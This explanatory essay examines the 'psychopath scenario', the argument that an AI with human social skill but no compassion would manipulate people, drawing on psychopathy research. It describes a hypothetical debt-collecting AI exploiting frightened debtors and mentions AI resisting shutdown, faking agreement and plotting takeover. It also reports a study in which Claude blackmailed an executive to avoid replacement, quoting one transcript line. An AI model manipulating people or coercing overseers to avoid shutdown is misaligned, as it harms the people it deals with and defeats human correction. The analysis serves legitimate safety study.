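# The "psychopath scenario": human-like manipulation without human limits as an AI risk

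## The argument and its premises

The psychopath scenario is, roughly, the argument that an advanced AI system would turn to manipulation and harm if it understood people as well as they understand each other and worked far faster than any person, but had no compassion, no body to protect and no death to fear. The argument compares such a system to people with psychopathy, a personality pattern marked by callousness, lack of remorse and manipulativeness. Writers on AI often prefer the word "sociopath", with much the same meaning. Manipulation here means influencing someone by getting around their reasoning or exploiting its weak points, rather than persuading them with reasons and true information.

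Suppose a lender hands its debt collection to such a system. The system can phone and write to debtors and move money, and its only instruction is to recover as much as possible. It talks to forty thousand people at once. It infers from their writing who is ashamed, lonely or frightened of a spouse finding out, and it tells each of them whatever gets the money soonest, without hating any of them. It threatens one man and sends weeks of friendly messages to a widow who has nobody else to talk to. A human collector with the same talent would get tired, would manage only a few dozen cases, might feel sick about the widow and would have to think about prison. The system has none of these limits, and when a line works on one debtor, every copy of the system can be using it within the hour.

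### Where the argument comes from

No published text appears to state the whole argument under the name "psychopath scenario", so the version here is a reconstruction. The name belongs to no particular author. Comparing AI to a psychopath is fairly common, and journalists were doing it in headlines by 2018.

Guillaume Thierry, in *Giving AI direct control over anything is a bad idea* (2023), comes closest to the core of the scenario. Thierry, a cognitive neuroscientist at Bangor University, had been relaxed about AI as long as it only advised people, but he is alarmed by AI that makes decisions. An advisory AI might suggest a diagnosis from an X-ray or propose remedies for a company's accounts. An executive AI would also prescribe the drugs, or recover the debts and make the transfers itself, perhaps with no limits on how. Such a system would lack emotion, which he believes is how people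 register the harm to people from an otherwise rational decision. If you leave out emotion, empathy and a moral compass, he writes, "you have created the perfect psychopath", a phrase that Fortune put in its headline when it reprinted the essay. His main example is a powerful AI given the job of solving the climate crisis. Because people cause the pollution, its first plan might be to drastically reduce the number of people, and it would have no aversion to harming them that would rule this out.

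Most of the disasters Thierry describes involve very little manipulation. In his examples, an AI tampers with sensors on food farms, crashes the 22,000 or so aircraft in the air at any moment, or shuts people out of their bank accounts across whole regions. Only one example works through people: a faked attack that provokes a nuclear power into retaliating. His essay is good support for the idea that an unfeeling decision-maker is dangerous, but he says almost nothing about social skill, and the danger he describes depends largely on humans choosing to hand over executive control.

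*Can we prevent AI from acting like a sociopath?* (2026), an article by Margaret Crable for USC Dornsife, a college of the University of Southern California, brings the body and death into the argument. Crable writes that human sociopaths feel little or no concern for other people's pain but do fear what may happen to themselves. An AI, she argues, feels nothing, so neither personal pain nor fear of death inhibits it, and she calls AI agents sociopathic "by their very nature". She argues that teaching a model to predict emotions and respond with suitable sympathy does not help, because human sociopaths also learn their reactions intellectually and this hardly stops them from doing harm. The neuroscientist Antonio Damasio, whom she quotes, wants to give machines something to lose by building in variables that represent the system's own health, which bad actions would disrupt and good ones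 would stabilize.

Crable's picture has a difficulty, because she also warns that threatening an AI with shutdown could give it a reason to evade detection, and a system that no threat could move would have no such reason. Her argument requires a system that avoids shutdown because shutdown would stop it from finishing its task, but that lacks the fear that makes a person think twice before taking a risk. The idea is coherent, but such a system would need more than an absence of feeling. Her evidence about existing models is also rather thin. Roshni Lulla, a doctoral student in psychology, told her that a little prompting is enough to get chatbots to behave sociopathically, while strongly pro-social prompts leave them more or less neutral. This finding concerns how easily a chatbot takes on a character, and it would hold whether or not the absence of feeling had anything to do with it.

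*The human biological advantage over AI* (2025) makes the same comparison in terms of empathy. Psychologists distinguish cognitive empathy, working out what another person feels, from affective empathy, sharing that feeling. According to the paper, psychopaths imitate affective empathy, which sometimes makes them much better than other people at winning trust. An AI that expresses sadness at someone's troubles would also be imitating it. The paper cites brain scans in which the regions usually involved in feeling empathy do not show the same activity in psychopaths. These scans are relevant to whether psychopaths lack affective empathy, but the claim that they are better at gaining trust needs separate evidence.

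The claims about superhuman skill and reach come from other sources. In remarks reported by MIT Sloan in 2023, Geoffrey Hinton, one of the computer scientists behind modern neural networks, said that AI can learn to manipulate people from Machiavelli and all the novels ever written, and that systems much smarter than us would do it so well that we would not realise what was going on. In Noema he points out that copies of one digital model can run on many machines, which makes the model immortal in a sense, and that thousands of copies can pool what each has learned. The AI safety researcher Steven Byrnes addresses motive in *Why we should expect ruthless sociopath ASI* (2026), arguing that a superintelligent system (ASI) built to pursue outcomes would be callous by default.

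### Four premises

Put together, these pieces give an argument with four premises.

1. The AI has human skill, or better, at reading and influencing people (the skill premise).
2. It lacks what restrains people: social instincts, meaning inborn drives such as compassion, guilt and the wish for approval, and also feeling, a vulnerable body and mortality (the restraint premise).
3. It lacks human limits of speed, number and lifespan (the scale premise).
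4. It has goals that deceiving or harming people would serve (the goals premise).

Without its skill, the debt collector would mostly be a nuisance, sending forty thousand clumsy messages that people learn to delete. It could still do damage, since emptying a bank account takes no insight into its owner. But that is the kind of damage Thierry describes, and the remedy would be locks and limits on access.

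If the restraint premise is false and the system does have something like compassion and guilt, it would treat the widow's distress as a reason against the plan. It could still do harm, since people with ordinary social instincts lie and cheat, and even a fairly kind system holding forty thousand conversations at once would be a worry. But this would be the familiar worry about giving anyone too much power, which doesn't depend on the system resembling a psychopath.

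An AI could also start with restraint and lose it later. In *Against Coercion*, the philosopher Sekatskaya (2026) imagines a "Psychopathy Pill" that would stop people caring about babies. She argues that people who care about babies would refuse it even for a reward, because taking it would put at risk something they value. An AI that controlled its own weights, the numbers that determine its behaviour, could take such a pill at any time, so its moral sense would last only as long as it chose to keep it. Sekatskaya thinks such a system could also refuse, provided that it wholeheartedly identified with its values and people treated it as an agent with rights. If developers instead impose values under threat of modification, she expects a system that fakes agreement and secretly plots a takeover. The refusal is convincing in the human case because people already care before they are offered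 the pill. But the restraint premise is that an AI would not care to begin with, so Sekatskaya has to rely on the moral habits that a model might absorb from human writing and from its training.

Without the scale premise, the debt collector is one unscrupulous person. Societies have long experience with such people, and gossip, prosecution and eventually death limit the damage they do. Speed, copying and an unlimited lifespan weaken all of these limits, but they don't give an AI a reason to deceive anyone.

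Thierry has come close to denying the goals premise. In a later essay, which Bangor University republished, he describes AI as a tool with no goals, desires or ethics except those that people put into its code. He says the danger comes from its master, whether a programmer, a corporation or a government. If he is right, the scenario no longer has a machine villain acting alone, but part of it still holds, because the debt collector does not have to want anything for itself. An instruction to recover money is a sufficient goal, as the instruction to fix the climate was in Thierry's earlier example, and the trouble comes from the means that the system finds. His later view does change who is to blame, and probably where one would look for a remedy.

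### Could, would, and would aim to

People who compare AI with psychopaths tend to shift between three conclusions of very different strength. The weakest is that an AI could manipulate better than people do. Skill and scale are enough to establish this, and it could be true of a system that never deceives anyone. A stronger conclusion is that an AI would manipulate people when doing so served its goals. This also requires the goals premise and the restraint premise, and the debt collector example illustrates it. The strongest conclusion is that an AI would seek manipulation and harm for their own sake.

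The phrase "optimiser for manipulation" applies only to that last conclusion. An optimiser is a system that searches for whatever scores highest on some measure, and for an optimiser for manipulation that measure would be manipulation itself. A route planner that sends a driver over a toll bridge is optimising for time, not tolls, and will choose a free road as soon as one is quicker. Likewise, the debt collector would send forty thousand polite letters offering fair repayment plans if they brought in more money. A real optimiser for manipulation would go on deceiving debtors even where honesty brought in more money, and the four premises give no reason to expect that. Callousness is a lack of concern for people, which does not by itself produce a wish to hurt them.

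A motive to manipulate could still come from people. A company might reward a model for changing people's minds by any means that worked, which would be very close to rewarding manipulation itself. Or a person might order a model to cause the harm. These are extra assumptions about what people do with AI, and anyone who wants the strongest conclusion has to argue for them separately.

*The Singularity Controversy, Part I* (2016) makes the related argument that the risk from superintelligent AI in general comes from indifference, not malevolence. We keep pigs in cramped cages because we like bacon, not because we set out to enslave the species. The distinction matters for prevention because an indifferent system will behave well wherever good behaviour is the better route to its goal, and people can try to create those conditions. This approach would not work on a system whose goal was to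 cause harm.

Risk assessors usually treat manipulation and loss of control as separate problems. The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, the work of more than 100 independent experts, classes manipulation as malicious use, in which a person directs the AI, and loss of control as a malfunction. Using evidence from before December 2025, the experts found that people were already using AI for manipulation in the real world, though not yet widely, and judged that the systems of that time lacked the capabilities to escape human control. The psychopath scenario combines the two problems, since the AI manipulates people without any human having ordered it to.

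### What a "copy of human intelligence" might be

The skill premise is that the machine has human social intelligence. People sometimes express this by calling the machine a copy of human intelligence, which could mean at least three different things.

- A brain emulation is a hypothetical program that reproduces a particular person's brain closely enough to think and act as that person would. It would behave like the original for the same underlying reasons, because the same chain of causes would run inside it.
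- A learning system built on the brain's principles would learn in the way that brains learn, without being a copy of anybody. Its character would depend on its experience and on which inborn drives, if any, its builders gave it.
- A language model is a program that has learned, from an enormous quantity of human text, to continue whatever text it receives. It reproduces what people write, and its inner workings need not resemble a brain's.

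*State of Brain Emulation Report 2025* (Zanichelli, Schons and colleagues, 2025) uses the example of a diary to explain the difference between an emulation and a language model. A model trained on someone's diary can convincingly imitate the writer's style and opinions. If asked about a childhood memory that the diary leaves out, it will probably make one up, whereas a true emulation would either find the memory or report that it was not there. The same question applies to conscience. A model trained on a diary full of remorse could write remorseful sentences, but it would remain an open question whether anything in the model functioned as remorse did in the writer.

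Human brain emulation is still far off. Researchers have complete wiring diagrams for adult fruit flies, but as Zanichelli and colleagues report, nobody has yet recorded the individual impulses of more than 90 percent of the neurons in any animal's brain at once. Byrnes instead has in mind a machine that learns as brains do, which he regards as profoundly different from the language models people use every day.

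The argument depends as much on how a machine learns as on what it copies. Language models, like most modern AI, use deep learning. Signals pass through layers of simple connected units, and each connection has a strength, called its weight. When the network makes a mistake in training, an algorithm adjusts the weights to improve performance. The resulting behaviour depends on the data and on what counts as a mistake in training, rather than on rules that someone wrote down.

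In imitative learning, a mistake is a failure to predict what a person would do, and for a language model that person is a writer. The model is given a stretch of text and predicts the next word, or piece of a word. The algorithm then adjusts the model's weights to make the one that actually came next more likely. After a vast number of repetitions, the model can write new text by outputting its predictions. Tracking what the people in a text want, fear and believe helps the model predict well, which is how it could learn from novels the lessons that Hinton worries about.

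Reinforcement learning does not require human behavior to copy. The system tries an action and receives a number, called the reward, and training makes highly rewarded actions more likely. A chess program can become very strong by playing against itself with a reward for winning, and it will find moves that no human taught it. A system trained this way may also find loopholes in its reward. This training can produce what writers on AI call a consequentialist agent, a system that chooses actions by searching for those that bring about the outcomes it is set to achieve. The term is unrelated to the ethical theory of the same name.

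An AI debt collector trained to imitate letters written by human collectors would write roughly as they do. It would be pushy in some places and restrained in others, because the letters contain both. If the same system were trained by reinforcement on money recovered, any behavior that brings in money would become more likely, including bullying, unless the reward also penalizes bullying.

Today's language models go through both. Developers first train them to predict text (pre-training), then adjust them in post-training, which includes reinforcement learning. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, earlier gains in capability came mostly from larger models and more data, while recent gains have come increasingly from post-training and from extra computing power during use. Byrnes attributes almost all of a language model's abilities to imitation. Both imitation of the people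 who wrote the training text and the behavior developers rewarded therefore shape a language model, and specialists disagree about how much each contributes.

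## Psychopathy in people and how well psychopaths manipulate

People who call an AI a psychopath assume that human psychopaths lack the feelings that hold others back, and that they are unusually good at manipulation, perhaps because they lack those feelings. Both beliefs are common, but psychologists have struggled to confirm either.

### What the diagnosis measures

Much of the modern picture of psychopathy comes from Hervey Cleckley, an American psychiatrist who published *The Mask of Sanity* in 1941. The patients he described were charming and seemed intelligent. They had no delusions and felt no remorse or lasting love. They were also very unreliable and followed no plan in life, which films about psychopaths tend to leave out. Many researchers doubted the idea or could not agree on how to define it, and according to The Marshall Project's *Have We Been Wrong About ‘Psychopaths’?* (2025),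 this still frustrated Cleckley when he died in 1984.

Robert Hare, a Canadian psychologist, gave researchers something to measure. In 1991 he published the Psychopathy Checklist-Revised (PCL-R), now the most common test for psychopathy in prisons and courts. A clinician interviews the person, goes through the records and scores each of twenty items 0, 1 or 2. Eighteen of the items fall into four groups:

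- Interpersonal: glib charm, a grandiose sense of self-worth, pathological lying, and conning or manipulating people.
- Affective, meaning to do with emotion: lack of remorse, shallow feelings, callousness or lack of empathy, and refusal to accept responsibility.
- Lifestyle: a need for stimulation, living off other people, no realistic long-term plans, impulsivity and irresponsibility.
- Antisocial: poor self-control, behaviour problems in childhood, juvenile delinquency, breaches of conditional release, and many different kinds of crime.

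The two remaining items are promiscuity and many short marital relationships. Researchers call the interpersonal and affective items Factor 1, and the lifestyle and antisocial items Factor 2.

The highest possible score is 40. Clinicians usually set the threshold for psychopathy at 25 or 30, according to Palo Alto University's *When Does a Man Become a Monster?* The average person scores about 4, the philosopher Monique Wonderly writes in *Psychopathy, Agency, and Practical Reason*.

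Factor 1 has eight items, so a brilliant liar with no conscience and an otherwise orderly life could score at most 16, well short of the 30 needed for the diagnosis. Someone with full marks on the other twelve items already has 24 points and needs only six from Factor 1. A chaotic and violent man with no great charm or cunning can therefore receive the same diagnosis as a smooth fraudster. The total also hides differences in how such people make decisions. *Rational, emotional, or both?*, a study of dilemmas about whether to sacrifice someone to save others, found that the four groups of items had contrasting links to people's choices.

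Psychologists call a brilliant liar with an orderly life a subclinical or "successful" psychopath. Such people score very high on Factor 1 and only slightly above normal on Factor 2. In *"All AIs are Psychopaths"?*, the legal scholar Elina Nerantzi (2025) describes them as capable of strategic thinking and often successful in white-collar jobs, especially in finance. She compares AI with them rather than with violent prisoners. But most of the research is on prisoners, because the checklist is used in prisons, so there is less evidence about the group she compares with AI.

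### Two kinds of empathy

A manipulator needs cognitive empathy to know what will work on a victim. Affective empathy should make manipulation harder, because the victim's distress would hurt the manipulator too. On the standard account, psychopaths have normal cognitive empathy and impaired affective empathy. Nerantzi quotes Jack Henry Abbott, a convict diagnosed with psychopathy, who wrote that he knew some emotions "only through words, reading, and in my immature imagination". She also cites several studies that link psychopathic traits to weak affective empathy but not to weak cognitive empathy.

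A Dutch experiment suggests that people with psychopathy can empathise when asked to, so "impaired" may be the wrong word for their empathy. Harma Meffert and colleagues scanned the brains of people with psychopathy and a comparison group while they watched films of two people touching hands in a loving, dismissive, painful or neutral way. They then showed the films again and asked everyone to empathise with the people in them. Finally, a researcher touched the participants' own hands in similar ways so that the team could locate the brain regions that process such contact. *People with psychopathy can empathize with others* (University of Groningen, 2013) reports that the psychopathic group showed less activity than the comparison group in regions for movement, emotion and touch during the first viewing. The difference almost disappeared when the researchers asked both groups to empathise.

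Perhaps, then, psychopaths can share other people's feelings but usually don't unless something prompts them. The University of Groningen goes further and suggests that this combination could make them ruthless when they hurt someone and sly when they seduce. That is speculation, because nobody in the scanner seduced or deceived anyone, and the researchers did not know whether psychopaths can switch empathy on and off at will. Brain activity also doesn't show directly what somebody feels, which is why *Cognitive Empathy in Subtypes of Antisocial Individuals*, a review that broadly accepts the team's reading, calls that reading somewhat speculative.

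### Knowing what is wrong

A person might lack sympathy for others and still know that cruelty is wrong. In 1995, the psychologist James Blair tested whether psychopaths know this, using the moral/conventional task from research on children. The experimenter describes moral misbehaviour, such as hitting or pulling hair, and conventional misbehaviour, such as talking in class, then asks whether each act would be acceptable if the teacher allowed it. The philosopher Neil Levy (2013) explains in *Psychopaths and blame* that children as young as three say talking would be fine and hitting would not.

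Blair's small group of imprisoned psychopaths failed to draw this line reliably. They tended to say that every transgression, even a conventional one, was wrong whatever the authorities said. Writers often take the result to mean the opposite, that psychopaths regard every rule as a convention. Some of the prisoners did talk that way when asked why it was wrong to hit a child, answering that it wasn't socially acceptable.

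Blair thought the prisoners defended every rule he mentioned because they wanted to look reformed and hoped for early release. If he was right, they were trying to manipulate him and doing it badly, since even a three-year-old knows that some rules are flexible.

In *Can psychopathic offenders discern moral wrongs?* (2012), Aharoni and colleagues removed the incentive to condemn everything. They gave 109 prisoners a list of transgressions and told them that half were wrong regardless of any rule. This time a prisoner's total psychopathy score did not predict how well he sorted the list, but his intelligence did. Levy reports that intelligence accounted for 54 percent of the variation in the answers.

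Levy does not accept that this shows intact moral knowledge. In his view, Blair asked the prisoners what they themselves thought was wrong, whereas Aharoni's team in effect asked them what most people think is wrong. An anthropologist can learn what a community forbids without sharing its beliefs, and an intelligent psychopath could learn his neighbours' morals in the same way. Knowing that exactly half the items belonged in each category also helped the prisoners. Even with this help, those who scored high on the affective items did worse.

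The difference between knowing the rules and believing in them may decide whether psychopaths are to blame for what they do, but it matters much less for manipulation. Anyone who can predict what others will condemn knows what to hide from them, and Aharoni's prisoners could apparently predict this about as well as their intelligence allowed.

In *Are Psychopaths Responsible?*, the philosopher Walter Sinnott-Armstrong describes a test that doesn't rely on what prisoners say about themselves. He and his collaborators tested whether morally loaded words such as "murder" set off an automatic negative response in less than a second, too fast for anyone to fake easily. The words did so in prisoners low in psychopathy, but the effect was much weaker or absent in those high in psychopathy, who still reacted normally to unpleasant things unrelated to morality. This is better evidence of a missing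 reaction than a prisoner's account of his own conscience, though it leaves open how much of these prisoners' later behavior the missing reaction explains.

### Do psychopaths manipulate well?

The most impressive evidence that psychopaths manipulate well comes from Canada. *Crime Profiles and Conditional Release Performance of Psychopathic and Non-Psychopathic Sexual Offenders* (Porter, Ten Brinke and Wilson, 2009) reviewed the files of 310 male federal offenders. Those with psychopathy were 2.5 times as likely as the others to succeed when they applied for conditional release, and the pattern held across different types of offence. This is surprising because parole boards that know about a diagnosis of psychopathy often treat it as a reason to keep someone locked up. The obvious explanation is that the psychopaths persuaded the boards, but this is an inference, because a file review shows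 the decision and not how the offenders obtained it.

Leanne ten Brinke, who worked on that study, later looked for successful psychopaths in finance. With Aimee Kish and Dacher Keltner, she studied 101 hedge fund managers for *Hedge Fund Managers With Psychopathic Tendencies Make for Worse Investors* (2017). They wanted to measure the Dark Triad, three related personality traits found in the general population: psychopathy, narcissism and Machiavellianism, which is a tendency towards cold, calculated scheming. They coded the managers' body language in video interviews instead of using the PCL-R. An investment advisory firm had recorded the interviews, partly as marketing. Young (2017) explains in *Contrary to stereotypes, study of hedge fund managers finds psychopaths make poor investors* that erratic emotional expression counted towards psychopathy and a dominant set of the jaw towards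 Machiavellianism.

The managers' funds returned an average of 7.27 percent a year between 2005 and 2015, and managers high in psychopathy did 0.88 percentage points worse, according to Fortune (2017). On a million dollars, they would have earned roughly $160,000 less over ten years. Narcissistic managers took more risk to earn the same returns. Machiavellianism, the trait closest to the popular idea of a master manipulator, made no difference.

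Judging personality from the set of someone's jaw is crude, and the decade included a global financial crisis, when ruthlessness might have hurt returns more than usual. Most of the managers also scored low on all three traits. A bigger problem is that returns measure investing skill, not manipulation. A manager could be a mediocre investor but very good at manipulating clients, and earlier research cited by ten Brinke and her colleagues describes psychopathic leaders as charming and persuasive people who perform poorly. Other studies have found that psychopaths are often promoted quickly in large organisations.

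Her earlier work on US senators comes closer to testing persuasion, since a senator needs colleagues to back a bill. Senators who showed behaviour associated with psychopathy were less likely to win co-sponsors, according to the Society for Personality and Social Psychology's *Best hedge fund managers are not psychopaths or narcissists*. But senators deal with each other for years, while a parole board sees an applicant briefly. Psychopathic people may do best with strangers and in short encounters, and lose their advantage once others can compare what they promised with what they did. This is only a guess, because the studies are few and measure psychopathy in different ways.

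Intelligence probably doesn't give psychopaths much of an advantage in manipulating people. Wonderly writes that they typically score at or above the average on intelligence tests, and that many can reason in sophisticated ways to manipulate others. But an average score is no advantage, and none of the twenty items on the checklist measures intelligence. A clever psychopath may still well be a dangerous manipulator, partly because of his intelligence.

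A long deception also requires patience, the clinical psychopath's weakest trait. Hare describes a man who stopped for beer on his way to a party and realized he had forgotten his wallet. He didn't want to walk back for it, so he picked up a heavy piece of wood and robbed the nearest petrol station, seriously injuring the attendant. The philosopher Jeanette Kennett, whose work Wonderly discusses, uses the story to argue that psychopaths are rational only in the short term. They often choose means that are far out of proportion to their goals, and their larger ambitions rarely last. A psychopath might plan to become a professional athlete and decide by evening to go into medicine instead, with no training for either.

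Heidi Maibom, another philosopher, adds that psychopaths overestimate their own abilities and have trouble changing course when something stops working. This would be a serious handicap for a con artist, who has to notice when the victim becomes suspicious. Marko Jurjako and Luca Malatesti give a more charitable interpretation of the laboratory evidence. They think psychopaths fail to take in certain information and might choose sensible means if they did. Either way, psychopaths can badly undermine the impression they are trying to make. One man told Hare that his mother was the most beautiful person in the world, then mentioned that he used to steal her jewellery, and added that he had never really known her.

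In theory, the subclinical psychopath avoids all of this by being callous without being impulsive. The closest the research comes to studying such people is its work on hedge fund managers and senators, and the psychopathic ones did slightly worse than their colleagues. But their record isn't conclusive evidence of what a patient machine could do. The debt collector in the psychopath scenario would never act on an impulse such as robbing a petrol station for beer, and it would still be manipulating the widow a month later.

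### Why psychopathy stays rare

According to the University of Groningen, about one percent of the population and ten percent of male prisoners are psychopaths. If exploiting people worked reliably, evolution might have produced many more of them. In *The Sociobiology of Sociopathy* (1995), the evolutionary psychologist Linda Mealey proposed that sociopathy, her term for psychopathy, is a cheating strategy that works only while few people use it. Biologists call this frequency dependence.

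Some invented numbers make the logic easier to follow. Say that an honest deal is worth 3 points to each side. Cheating a trusting partner is worth 5 to the cheat, and a suspicious partner walks away, which leaves the cheat with nothing. While cheats are rare, hardly anyone bothers to check up on strangers. If nine partners in ten are trusting, a cheat averages 4.5 points a deal and does better than an honest person. So cheats multiply, more people lose money to them, and more people start checking. By the time only half of the partners are trusting, a cheat averages 2.5 and would have done better to be honest. The two strategies do equally well when 60 percent of partners are trusting, and the number of cheats should settle wherever it produces that much suspicion. (This ignores what the victims lose, but including it would move the balance point without changing the argument.)

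Cheats also do best where reputations spread slowly and they can keep moving to new towns. Even if cheats are rare overall, one whose whole village knows about him has nobody left there to cheat. Cheating works only while most people keep cooperating, because cheats depend on exploiting them.

Mealey applied the idea to a small group whom she thought genetically disposed to cheat in almost any surroundings. She distinguished them from people who cheat because their circumstances leave them few better ways to compete. Her account predicts that the first group should stay small, but many conditions are rare for other reasons, so a prevalence of one percent is weak support for it.

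*Putting cognition into sociopathy* (1995), a commentary on Mealey's article, argues that her account leaves out the thinking that links genes to behaviour, and that nobody can fully understand sociopathy without describing it. Mealey had suggested, for instance, that the genes behind sociopathy in men might show up in women as Briquet's syndrome, a disorder involving many physical complaints with no medical explanation. The commentary objects that she did not consider what mental differences between men and women could turn the same genes into two such different conditions.

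### Larsen's case against the diagnosis

Mealey assumed that psychopaths are a real group in need of explanation. Rasmus Rosenberg Larsen, who teaches philosophy and forensic science at the University of Toronto, doubts that such a group exists. In *Psychopathy Unmasked* (2025), he argues that research has never confirmed the common claims about psychopaths. He says that people with the diagnosis are not meaningfully more violent than other offenders and do not reliably lack empathy or impulse control. He wants courts to stop using the diagnosis. If he is right about impulse control, the main reason for thinking that psychopaths plan poorly no longer holds, and the man with the piece of wood can't be treated as a typical case.

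His best evidence concerns empathy. With three colleagues, he reviewed 66 studies of 5,711 people whom clinicians had assessed with Hare's checklists. The studies used questionnaires about empathy or asked people to identify emotions in faces and videos. Palo Alto University reports that only 182 of the 1,672 results, about 11 percent, were statistically significant. The share was also about 11 percent in studies with high statistical power, which are more likely to detect a real difference, and about 19 percent in low-powered studies. If psychopaths really differed in empathy, one would expect the high-powered studies to find the difference more often.

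Counting results this way does not show how large any difference is, and it can miss a small but real one. Larsen and his colleagues did not pool the numbers because more than a third of the studies had reported their statistics incompletely. Still, 1,490 results without a significant difference are hard to reconcile with the idea that psychopaths obviously lack empathy. They also count against the idea that psychopaths are gifted at reading people. Someone with that gift should be unusually good at recognising emotions, and there is no sign in the review that psychopaths are.

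Larsen also considers the evidence on moral judgment and the brain weak. He cites a 2018 review by Marshall, Watts and Lilienfeld, which found that psychopaths' differences on tests of moral judgment are "by no means robust". He told The Marshall Project that more than a hundred brain imaging studies have produced no consistent pattern. Most of these studies were done on prisoners and did not properly account for head injuries, drug use or solitary confinement. This weakens the brain-scan evidence that AI writers cite as proof that psychopaths only imitate empathy.

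Even Ted Bundy, the serial killer people usually name as an example of a charming psychopath, matches that description poorly. In *Time to Turn Psychopathy Over to AI?*, Cooperman (2026) quotes Larsen, who describes Bundy as having delusions, low self-esteem and a history of social awkwardness.

Researchers who defend the diagnosis mostly accept that the results are messy and blame the tests. In *Why we may be looking at psychopathy all wrong*, the forensic psychologist Ava Green argues that how well someone names the emotion in a photograph is a poor guide to how they behave in a relationship, or when they have something to gain. She suggests that a psychopath may have some basic empathy and switch it off when it's in his interest. This fits Meffert's experiment fairly well, but the theory is hard to refute, because a psychopath's failure on an empathy test supports it and a pass can be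 explained by saying he left his empathy on. Her argument needs a study that observes people switching their empathy on or off.

Green also points to evidence that the PCL-R helps to predict reoffending and misconduct in prison. Larsen and his colleagues consider the link moderate at best. The checklist awards points for juvenile delinquency and a varied criminal record, so some of its success must come from past crime predicting future crime, which it would do whether or not the offender had a conscience.

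Henry Richards, a forensic psychologist in Seattle, complains that Larsen has no convincing alternative theory of why a small number of people commit so many crimes. It is fair to ask Larsen for one, but a diagnosis can be unsound even if no one has a replacement.

Green also suggests that psychopathic traits vary by degree, so researchers who compare people on either side of a cut-off will miss much of the pattern. Vize and colleagues (2026) studied these traits in daily life by collecting people's reports of their feelings and behaviour as they went along. *Practical Contributions of Psychopathy Research*, a commentary on the study, describes minimal evidence in two samples that psychopathic traits explained what people reported. People may not have reported honestly, but the result doesn't support the idea that mild psychopathy is easy to see outside prison, where successful psychopaths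 would be expected.

Cooperman finds Larsen's alternative more disturbing than the diagnosis, because it would mean that the people we call evil know exactly what their victims feel and don't care. The restraint premise would also lose its best-known human example. If psychopaths have roughly normal empathy, their crimes are not evidence of what happens when empathy is missing, and the claim that an unfeeling AI would do harm needs other support.

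## Which psychopathic traits AI systems share

Nerantzi compares AI agents with subclinical psychopaths, the callous but orderly kind, on only two properties. She argues that both are "amoral yet rational", meaning that they lack moral emotions such as guilt and compassion and are good at finding means to their ends. By AI she means systems that choose whichever action they expect will best achieve a goal set by engineers. Journalists have made the comparison more loosely. The Next Web's *What can psychopaths teach us about AI?* (2019) called every AI agent an artificial psychopath simply because it lacks the full range of human emotion, a criterion that would also apply to a chess program.

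### Amoral yet rational

Nerantzi argues that AI systems are amoral because guilt requires an ability to feel, and nobody has shown that any AI has one. In her view, software that answers an angry caller soothingly only imitates empathy, as she thinks psychopaths do. Her argument about people relies on research that links guilt and compassion to decent behaviour, and on the studies of psychopaths' empathy and moral judgement that Larsen considers weak.

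She calls psychopaths rational because they are not delusional and can choose suitable means to an end, which is also what engineers build AI agents to do. She compares both to *homo economicus*, the perfectly self-interested person of economic theory. An agent like this will blackmail its opponent if its goal is to win a game of chess, and it may manipulate the market if its goal is profit.

Research on prisoners may be a poor guide to the orderly psychopaths she has in mind. Novelli reports in *Psychopathic Killer Robots!* that psychopaths who stay out of prison don't show the same lack of fear as criminal psychopaths, or the same abnormal activity in the amygdala, a brain region involved in fear and emotional learning. If that is right, the psychopaths who best fit the description "rational" don't fit "amoral" as well.

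Nerantzi concedes that psychopaths are conscious and can feel pleasure and pain, whereas no AI is known to. A psychopath could in principle feel guilt but doesn't, while an AI without sentience could not feel it at all. She also concedes that an AI agent chooses its actions but can't choose or reconsider its goals. This second difference weakens her comparison more than she allows, because she also describes both as calculating their own interest, yet the debt collector gains nothing from the money it recovers. A psychopath cheats for himself, so other people can bribe him or threaten him with prison. It isn't obvious what would similarly influence a system working towards somebody else's goal.

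But Nerantzi is asking whether anyone can be morally or criminally responsible without moral emotions, not predicting what AI will do. She concludes that people who excuse AI from blame because it has no moral emotions should be ready to excuse psychopaths too, although courts currently hold them responsible. If someone instead thinks psychopaths deserve punishment because they can reason about what they do, they can't exempt AI for lacking guilt. They could still exempt it for another reason, such as its inability to suffer from a punishment.

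### Are language models emotionless?

In early 2025, Nerantzi called the absence of moral emotions in AI uncontroversial. Researchers have since looked for emotions inside language models, and they disagree about what to call what they found.

*Emotion Concepts and their Function in a Large Language Model* (Sofroniew, Kauvar and colleagues, 2026) is the best-known study and comes from Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models. The team had Claude Sonnet 4.5 write stories about characters who felt each of 171 emotions, without naming the emotion. The emotions included blissful, vindictive, guilty, remorseful and compassionate. A model's internal activity at each step is a long list of numbers. The team averaged these numbers over the stories for each emotion, then subtracted the average for all the emotions, which left a distinctive pattern for each one.

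The patterns respond to meaning as well as to emotional words. In one test, a user wrote that he felt great because he had taken Tylenol. When the team raised the stated dose from 1,000 to 8,000 milligrams, the pattern for "terrified" became stronger, although the user was still cheerful.

The team then added patterns to the model while it was running, which researchers call steering. In one scenario, the model plays an office assistant that learns from company emails that another AI will soon replace it and that the executive in charge is having an affair. Without steering, the model blackmailed him in 22 percent of runs. Adding the "desperate" pattern raised the figure to 72 percent, and adding the "calm" pattern reduced it to zero. When the team suppressed "calm", one transcript read "IT'S BLACKMAIL OR DEATH. I CHOOSE BLACKMAIL." The team used an early version of the model because the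 later one too often treated the scenario as a possible test.

The model became more dangerous with more of something like emotion, whereas psychopaths are supposed to be dangerous because they have too little. One result does look like psychopathy, though. Suppressing "nervous" also led to more blackmail, and this time the model was confident and expressed few moral reservations.

Sofroniew and colleagues call these patterns "functional emotions" and do not claim that Claude feels anything. The patterns mostly track the emotion relevant to the next few words, and the same patterns represent the emotions of the assistant, the user and characters in a story. They are probably not unique to Claude. *Where Do Models Find Happiness?* (van der Ben, Baur and colleagues, 2026) found a similar division between pleasant and unpleasant emotions in two small open models, but did not test whether it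 affected behaviour.

Goldenberg and Gross (2026), in *Do Large Language Models Have Emotions?*, think that even the term "functional emotions" claims too much. Fear narrows a person's attention, speeds up their decisions and prepares their body to act, and these changes last for a while. Goldenberg and Gross see no such combination of changes in Claude and conclude that it has learned the concepts of emotions from human writing. *Functional Emotion Without Character* (2026) adds that a model can represent fear while attributing it to a user or a fictional character. Evidence that an emotion belonged to the system itself would have to track that system's own history.

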